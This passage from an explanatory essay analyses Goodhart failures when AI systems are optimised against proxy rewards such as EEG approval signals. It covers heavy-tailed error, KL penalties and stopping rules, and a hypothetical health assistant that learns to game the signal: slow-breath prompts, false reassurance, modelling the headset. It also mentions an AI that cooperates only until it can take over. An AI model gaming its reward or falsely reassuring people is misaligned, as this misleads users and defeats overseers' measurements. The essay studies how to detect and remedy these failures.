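A curve fitted to one set of reward models doesn't explain why the goal falls, but later theory attributes much of the fall to the tail of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared several tails for a goal that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the error. With exponential error, the goal rises and then levels off as optimisation pressure increases, which is weak failure. With a power law, where the probability of a large error falls much more slowly, the goal rises and then drops back to the average of unselected outputs, which is strong failure.

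When errors follow a power law, the worst outputs can end up at the top of the ranking. Suppose the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³. Errors of at least x then average 1.5x. To pass a threshold of 10, an output with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass have an average score of 15. An output with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average score of 1 + 13.5 = 14.5, which is lower than that of the worse outputs.

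El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. By this rule, a developer with a correlation of 0.9 can narrow the candidates to the top 49%, while narrowing them to the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from calculations for small errors, so it shouldn't be applied to a decoder with a correlation of 0.5, for which it gives a fraction above 1. It does show that a high correlation offers little protection if the error has a heavy tail.

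*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. If error has the same 1/x³ tail, a model can produce errors above 1,000 in half a percent of outputs, instead of one in a billion, with a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats. This raises the average error, and with it the score, by about 7.5. If error were normally distributed, making errors above 1,000 equally common would require a divergence of about 2,500 nats. With a heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero as these outputs become rarer and their errors larger, so a penalty can't prevent a huge score with no gain in the goal. The proof establishes that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training would more often produce other models.

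Kwa and colleagues also proved that if goal and error are independent and both have light tails, loosening the penalty makes the goal rise without limit, provided the goal has no upper bound. They then examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. If that is typical, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the goal instead, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

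The startling clips show how that can happen. Every component of their score is normal, yet approval still falls because the startle that inflates the score also frightens the viewer. Kwa and colleagues give a simpler case, in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal but varies only for mediocre outputs. Strong selection then picks mediocre outputs, because only their scores can be raised by error.

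Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a related case for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have normally distributed scores with a higher average, μ_c, and wrong answers have scores with a larger spread, σ_w. A small sample favours the higher average and a large one favours the larger spread. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly

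n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If approved clips average one point more than disapproved ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 respectively, the turning point n* is about 3,000 candidates. If the disapproved clips instead have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* drops to about 7. A developer might not even report such a modest difference in spread.

The method of optimisation also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail is heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law's, best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. The selected output's score can then grow only as a power of ln n. Training has no such limit, because it can concentrate on a few extreme outputs.

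Even a complete description of the error's tail would not be enough to predict the level of optimisation pressure at which failure appears. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example with dependent error in which the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because of how the example ties large errors to bad outputs.

### The tail of a brain or body signal

The experiments on brain feedback report accuracy, F1 scores and success rates, which don't measure how often a decoder makes a very large error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls more generally for studies of tails in real applications. For approval signals, one can at least reason about where a heavy tail might come from.

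The errors that defeat a KL penalty are unlikely to come from the person's response itself, since a heart can beat only so fast. Equipment has no such limit, so a developer who rewards raw amplitude might face these errors whenever an electrode comes loose.

Most of the decoders described so far return a probability, which can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. Some methods remove this protection by converting probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.999999 becomes 13.8.

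A bounded score can also fail without a heavy tail. Suppose a loose electrode makes the decoder return 0.99 in one recording out of 1,000, whatever the person is looking at, while genuine readings never exceed 0.95. If the highest-scoring output is selected, its score comes from a faulty reading 9.5% of the time with 100 candidates, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. An output selected this way is no better than a random one, so as the number of candidates grows, approval rises at first and then falls back to its starting level. Making a second recording for each selected output would expose most of these cases, unless the fault persists.

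### When to stop

A developer who wants to stop optimising before approval falls can't tell from the score when to do so. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule for small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. They paired true rewards with imperfect proxies and trained agents on the proxies with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure is specific to their randomly generated rewards, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline.

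Their explanation is geometric. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches a face and has to move along it, in a new direction that may reduce the true reward. Each further face it reaches changes its direction again, which may also reduce the true reward.

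The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction, where θ is the largest angle between the proxy and the goal that the developer thinks possible. If θ is 30 degrees, the developer stops when the rate of gain has fallen to half of that maximum, and if it is 60 degrees, at 87%, which may be almost immediately. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. For an approval signal, the developer also has to estimate θ from judgements of considered approval, because the angle can't be measured from the signal alone.

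Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that finding a stopping point for best-of-n is simple because the goal changes direction at most once. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses their account to argue that an imperfect proxy does not imply any particular curve. For example, a score that is always three points too high still ranks outputs perfectly.

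Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded goal, which is too general. Suppose people approve only of outputs that score between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th. The chance that they approve of the highest-scoring candidate is 9% with one candidate, 70% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 100,000, so the curve turns twice, contrary to the theorem. The theorem does hold if average approval, plotted against the score, turns at most once. That may be common, but it is an assumption about people that the developer has to check.

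The check requires approval data. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method uses examples with both proxy and true scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates how true usefulness varies with score rank in an audit set to decide when to limit the number of candidates. A developer could collect similar data by asking viewers for an informed judgement of clips from every part of the ranking, especially the top, because a random sample would rarely include clips from there.

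Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no such labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average represents the correct answers, and calculates n* from both distributions. This could be dangerous with an approval signal. If false reassurance evokes more relief than honest answers do, the rule would label the false reassurance as correct and might lead the developer to keep sampling.

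### How far the neural experiments have gone

Experiments with brain signals as feedback apply relatively little optimisation pressure. The table compares them with a search for sentences that increase brain activity and with the largest best-of-n test by Gao and colleagues.

| Experiment | Amount of optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Kim and colleagues) | 3 movements, 60 to 90 actions per person | At most 1.1 nats per action |
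| Gazing robot (Ehrlich and Cheng) | 50 rounds per run | Not comparable |
| Image generator (Zhang and colleagues) | Up to 5 attempts | About 0.5 nats from selection |
| Film reviews (Harada and Oseki) | 506 training pairs in the matched comparison | Not comparable |
| Sentence search (Tuckute and colleagues) | 250 of 1.8 million sentences | 8.9 nats |
| Reward models (Gao and colleagues) | Best of 60,000 | About 10 nats |

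The optimisation pressure on the image generator can be estimated from the acceptance rates calculated earlier. With Stable Diffusion XL, the decoder would accept about 21% of first images, and a loop that stops at the first acceptance or after five attempts would raise the share of accepted images to about 70%. This amounts to 0.54 nats, compared with 0.47 nats for GPT-4o Image. The rewritten prompts changed the images further, but the language model steered those changes, not the EEG.

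Success at such low pressure is weak evidence of what would happen at high pressure. For example, two hypothetical decoders could have curves that follow Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, both with a = 1 but one with b = 0.1 and the other with b = 0.3.

| KL divergence | Approval gained with b = 0.1 | Approval gained with b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 2.8 nats | 1.39 | 0.83 (its peak) |
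| 10 nats | 2.16 | 0.16 |

At half a nat of optimisation pressure, both decoders look helpful, and a study with ten participants could easily miss the difference between them. At 10 nats, one delivers more than thirteen times as much approval as the other.

Reinforcement learning in simulation probably applies more optimisation pressure, because the learner can repeat its task far more often than a person could watch it. Kim, Shin and Jang's simulated arm and McDuff and Kapoor's car both did worse when the signal had a large weight in the reward. This is consistent with the signal becoming misleading once it outweighs the task, though the evidence from the arm is tentative.

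## How can one tell which failure is occurring, and what if the wrong remedy is used?

Suppose a company trains a health assistant partly on the ratings people click after each answer and partly on an EEG satisfaction score from paid testers. It calibrated the EEG decoder on short answers from the original assistant. Over eight weeks of training, the average EEG score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The company also asks the testers to rate how much they still approve of each answer a week later, when they know more. This later rating falls from 4.0 to 3.7 out of 5. During the same period, the assistant starts writing longer answers in unusual layouts and often invites readers to take a slow breath before reading on.

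*Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns language models trained for legal reasoning, defines two measures that could alert the company. One is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. The other is a "regret gap":

gap = rise in proxy − c · (rise in true reward)

The constant c is calculated from the first tenth of training, when the paper assumes that the score and the later rating rise together. If the score rose by 0.02 in that phase and the later rating by 0.1, c is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, and the gap by week eight is 0.15 − 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.21.

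The gap is the better warning sign here because the correlation shrinks among strongly selected outputs even while selection still helps. A steady discount for noise is already part of c, so it leaves the gap at zero. Neither measure identifies the cause, and both lag by a week because they depend on the later ratings.

### Four explanations for the same curves

If the failure is regressional, the company has been rewarding readings that were high partly by chance. High scores should then drop on a second reading, and the later ratings should rise less than the score. A fall in average approval below the original assistant's doesn't fit this failure. When noise is independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, so selecting for high scores cannot by itself cause such a fall, even if the noise has a heavy tail. Noise can still make training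 erratic, but then repeated training runs should go wrong in different ways.

If the failure is extremal, the score should still track later ratings for short, ordinary answers but not for the long answers or those with odd layouts. Demski and Garrabrant describe this failure as a sharp change in behaviour, often with little or no warning, so a sudden drop in ratings would suggest it. A gradual drop wouldn't rule it out, because the averaged curves that Gao and colleagues measured bent smoothly.

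The slow breath suggests a causal failure, since it may calm readers and raise the score without improving the answer. If so, the problem should disappear when the company instead takes an assistant that never trained on the signal and just picks its high-scoring answers.

In an adversarial failure, a tester is trying to earn a bonus, or the assistant itself has an internal model of the headset and acts to raise its reading. The behaviour should then depend on what the tester or the assistant knows about the measurement.

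### Measuring the same answers again

The company should start by measuring the same answers again, because luck in the scores would distort every later comparison. Suppose 200 high-scoring answers from the last week average 0.90 and 200 random ones average 0.75. On a second reading, the averages are 0.78 and 0.72. The gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.06, so about 60% of it was noise. But if old answers from the original assistant still score 0.60 on today's equipment, luck can't explain most of the rise to 0.72 among the random answers.

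The random answers control for habituation and fatigue, which probably caused their drop of 0.03. Without these answers, the company would have blamed noise for the whole drop from 0.90 to 0.78. To guard against fatigue in their 90-minute sessions, Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the images, gave people breaks of about three minutes between blocks, and asked them afterwards how alert they felt (4.07 out of 5 on average).

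Presentation order can affect brain signals even in a careful experiment. Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals*, recorded EEG while people used a search engine and found that a page's position in the list had a small but significant effect on the EEG measure. They estimated that moving a page down six places changed the measure about as much as lowering its relevance by one grade on a four-point scale. They attribute this to people's habit of expecting the best results at the top, though tiredness could have a similar effect.

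New readers would avoid habituation but bring their own tastes. Even a high second measurement doesn't rule out a repeated error, such as one from a badly fitted headset.

### Fresh ratings inside and outside the calibration range

Next, the company sorts answers into those that resemble the calibration set and those that don't. For each answer it collects an EEG score, an immediate rating and a later rating. Suppose the familiar answers do well on all three, while the unfamiliar ones have an average EEG score of 0.80 but an average later rating of 3.0. That pattern suggests extremal failure, and the immediate rating helps show where it occurred. If readers disliked the unfamiliar answers at once, the decoder probably misread their reactions. If readers first rated those answers 4.5, the decoder may have been right about their satisfaction, and refitting it won't help.

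Delayed regret complicates this test because it also occurs with models trained without brain signals. In *RLHS* (2025), a model trained by ordinary RLHF produced higher immediate satisfaction than one trained on simulated hindsight, but the hindsight model did better on later ratings, true utility and regret. A gap between immediate and later ratings is therefore not evidence against the EEG score in particular. The company needs to compare its assistant with a second one trained on clicked ratings alone. If the second assistant's later ratings fall just as far, the problem is rewarding first reactions of any kind.

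Later ratings also depend on what happens after the answer is given. A patient whose mole turns out to be dangerous may resent even a careful answer. Assigning answers to readers at random spreads such cases evenly across the kinds of answer being compared. The company should also get both a familiar and an unfamiliar answer to each question, because hard questions tend to produce long answers and could otherwise skew the comparison.

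### Selecting answers or acting on readers

To test for causal failure, the company asks the original assistant for ten answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest EEG score. It then compares these selected answers with answers from the trained assistant that have the same score on a second reading. First readings would overstate the selected answers' scores, since the company chose them partly because of lucky readings. If the selected answers are later rated 4.2 and the trained assistant's answers 3.7, the way the trained assistant raised the score has weakened the score's link to later ratings.

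An extremal failure could also produce that difference, because the trained assistant has moved further from the calibration range. To tell the two apart, the company can restrict the comparison to short, ordinary answers, or add the slow breath to a random half of them, as in the earlier test with the joke.

Good ratings for the winners of ten also support selecting from ten, but not necessarily from 10,000, where unfamiliar outputs matter more.

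### Changing or hiding the metric

The last test changes what the assistant knows about the measurement while its rewards stay the same. The assistant is told about a sensor that never appeared in training, such as a glove that measures finger temperature. This is a better test than telling it that nobody is wearing a headset, because a trained habit might depend on the word "headset". If the assistant now suggests holding a warm drink while reading, it is probably working out how to raise the measured temperature. If it keeps suggesting a slow breath, that looks more like a habit.

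A negative result means little if the assistant can recognise the test. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes an AI that does what people want only when it lacks the power to take over.

The company can pay a random half of the testers a flat fee instead of the bonus and hide their scores from them. If scores fall in that half while later ratings stay the same, some testers were probably faking. But testers may also read less carefully without a bonus, so the company should check whether they understood the answers. Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that randomly assigning different metrics to different groups helps to evaluate the metrics later. He also warns that secrecy wears off as people infer from their rewards what earned them, so the comparison should be short.

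### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated readings | Helps | Little effect | Can make it worse | Dilutes a few fakers if many people take part |
| KL penalty or quantilisation | Little effect | Helps if bad outputs were rare | Helps if the tactic was rare | Helps if the tactic was rare |
| Refitting on fresh recordings and ratings | Little effect | Corrects wrong scores | Little effect | Helps until someone finds another error |
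| Selecting finished outputs only | No effect | Little effect | Helps | Removes the AI's training incentive, not other people's |
| Secrecy and flat pay | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Helps for a while |
| More accurate decoder | Helps | Corrects wrong scores | Can make it worse | Can make it worse |
| Later, informed ratings | Adds evidence, with its own noise | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the person is still deceived |

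**Averaging.** Suppose the slow breath really adds 0.05 to the score of an otherwise identical answer, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. With one reading per answer, the version with the breath wins 59% of comparisons. If the company mistakes the problem for noise and averages nine readings per answer, that version wins 76%, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes let the plain answer win.

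**KL penalty.** A harmful change can be small on average. Let 2% of readers be especially nervous, and let the original assistant falsely reassure 10% of them. If training makes it reassure all of them falsely and changes nothing else, the KL divergence averaged over readers is

0.02 × ln(1/0.10) = 0.046 nats

Picking the better of two answers for everyone produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats. The penalty would also treat a gain in score from false reassurance the same as an equal gain from a clearer explanation, if both required the same divergence.

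**Fresh feedback.** For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new feedback and refitting the reward model in k rounds adds b · d · ln k to the final goal score, with b and d as in their earlier formula. With b at 0.2 and d at 3, four rounds add about 0.83, but the regressional loss remains. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay constant across rounds and that the distances from each round can be added together. For the health assistant, additional immediate ratings would include the same misplaced relief, so the benefit also depends on what the new feedback measures.

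Hiding the score from a tester doesn't fix a loose electrode. It may delay the repair, because she can't report that her readings look wrong if she can't see them.

**A more accurate decoder.** Suppose a plain answer leaves 60% of readers satisfied and the slow breath raises this to 80%, although nobody approves of the answer more on reflection. If the decoder classifies both states correctly with probability p, the breath raises the share of favourable readings by

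(2p − 1) × 0.2

That is 0.08 at 70% accuracy and 0.18 at 95%. The better decoder more than doubles the reward for the manipulation because the satisfaction it detects is real. It increases the reward for good answers by the same factor, so it still helps when the problem is noise.

### When failures combine

Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the failures often occur together. *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains that an adversary can manipulate a few cases with extreme scores more easily than all cases, and a developer who keeps only the top scores selects those few.

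Suppose the vitamin seller from the earlier example supplies some of the candidate answers and finds a layout that is new to the decoder and gets a score of 0.95. A second reading gives the same score, which is evidence against noise. The fresh ratings match the score for ordinary layouts but not for this one, which suggests extremal failure. Comparing selecting with acting shows no difference, since the seller's answers win by selection alone. When the company then hides the scores, the seller can no longer find new layouts that work and the problem fades, which suggests adversarial failure.

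These results are compatible, because the seller causes the failure by using a layout for which the decoder wasn't calibrated. The company therefore needs both remedies. If it only refits the decoder, the seller can look for another layout, and if it only bans him, the assistant may find the same layout in training.

The tests can also disagree because two failures contribute to the same score. In the repeated readings above, noise accounted for 60% of the high scorers' advantage, but the remaining 40% might come from the slow breath. A company that stopped testing after finding the noise would average its readings and reward the slow breath more reliably.

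### What explicit ratings add

Brain and body signals often disagree with what people report. *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild* (2021) compared students' ratings of their own engagement with physiological measurements. Students with similar physiological patterns sometimes reported very different engagement, and students with similar ratings sometimes had very different patterns. The paper presents this as a reason not to treat self-report alone as the truth. It is an equally good reason not to rely on physiology alone, because the disagreement doesn't show which measure was wrong.

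In narrow tasks, the brain signal may be the better label. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reports user studies in which ErrPs gave more accurate labels than explicit labelling, with less delay and more comfort. But measuring accuracy requires a correct label, and a health answer has none when someone reads it.

Ye and colleagues tested a combination of EEG and clicks. Their EEG decoder ranked a relevant page above an irrelevant one about 70% of the time. When they reordered pages that people had already seen, the best fixed weights were five parts EEG to two parts clicks. For pages people hadn't seen, the best weights were three parts EEG, one part clicks and one part a text-based estimate of relevance, and adjusting the weights to the situation worked better still. One such situation was the "bad click", where someone opens a page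 that turns out to be useless. EEG may record the disappointment that follows, which a click can't.

This is good evidence that EEG can correct a careless action. But Ye and colleagues treated people's explicit relevance ratings as the truth for the pages they had seen, so the result doesn't show that EEG improves on a considered rating. Also, no one wrote the pages to raise the EEG score, so the best weight for EEG in such data may be far too high once an AI trains on the signal.

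The health assistant's two rewards have partly independent errors. A tired tester may click the wrong button, and a tense muscle may distort the EEG, but neither mistake obviously makes the other more likely. The slow breath may raise the EEG score without changing the rating, so comparing the two could expose it. False reassurance raises both, so comparing them wouldn't expose it. Manheim similarly points out that testing more subjects in schools doesn't help if students cheat on all the tests.

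### Reward, weight or warning

Using the signal as a reward reinforces anything the assistant does that raises it. This is easiest to defend when the person's immediate reaction is already the judgement the developer wants, as with the robot arm that moved the wrong way. Donoso also suggests penalising signs of negative emotion, but that would discourage a health assistant from giving frightening news, even when it is true.

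A weight is safer because the signal only changes how much each rating counts, for example when the EEG suggests that a tester is unsure. It can still reverse the result. Suppose 40% of readers approve of an answer (+1) and 60% disapprove (−1), for an average of −0.2. If the assistant writes so confidently that the disapproving readers doubt themselves, and their ratings count half, the average becomes

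(0.4 − 0.3) / (0.4 + 0.3) = +0.14

Keeping all weights between 0.9 and 1.1 would prevent this reversal, at the price of a smaller correction for careless ratings.

When the company uses the signal only as a warning, it keeps the signal out of training. It compares the signal with the ratings and later asks people again about answers where the two disagree. *Goodhart Taxonomy* similarly suggests optimising one proxy and using another, with independent errors, to estimate the true value. Out of 1,000 answers, the company might follow up the 50 with the largest disagreement and 50 chosen at random. It needs the random ones to detect false reassurance, which raises both measures and so produces no disagreement.

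The warning, like any second signal kept in reserve, becomes less reliable if the company uses it to select assistants. Manheim cites a similar case in which airlines came to treat a limit on flight crews' working hours as a target.

A warning is the best default for the health assistant, because its testers can rate answers and their first reactions are a poor guide to medical advice. Donoso cites the view that brain data is worth collecting when it costs less than behavioural data or contains information that behaviour can't reveal. Signs that a tester was confused despite giving a high rating could meet the second condition.

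Zhang and colleagues want such systems to support deliberate human decisions rather than replace them. But the people they had in mind may be unable to type or speak, and a warning that asks for a typed rating is useless to those who can't type. The nearest substitute may be to show the person the answer a second time, after they have learned more, and measure their signals again.
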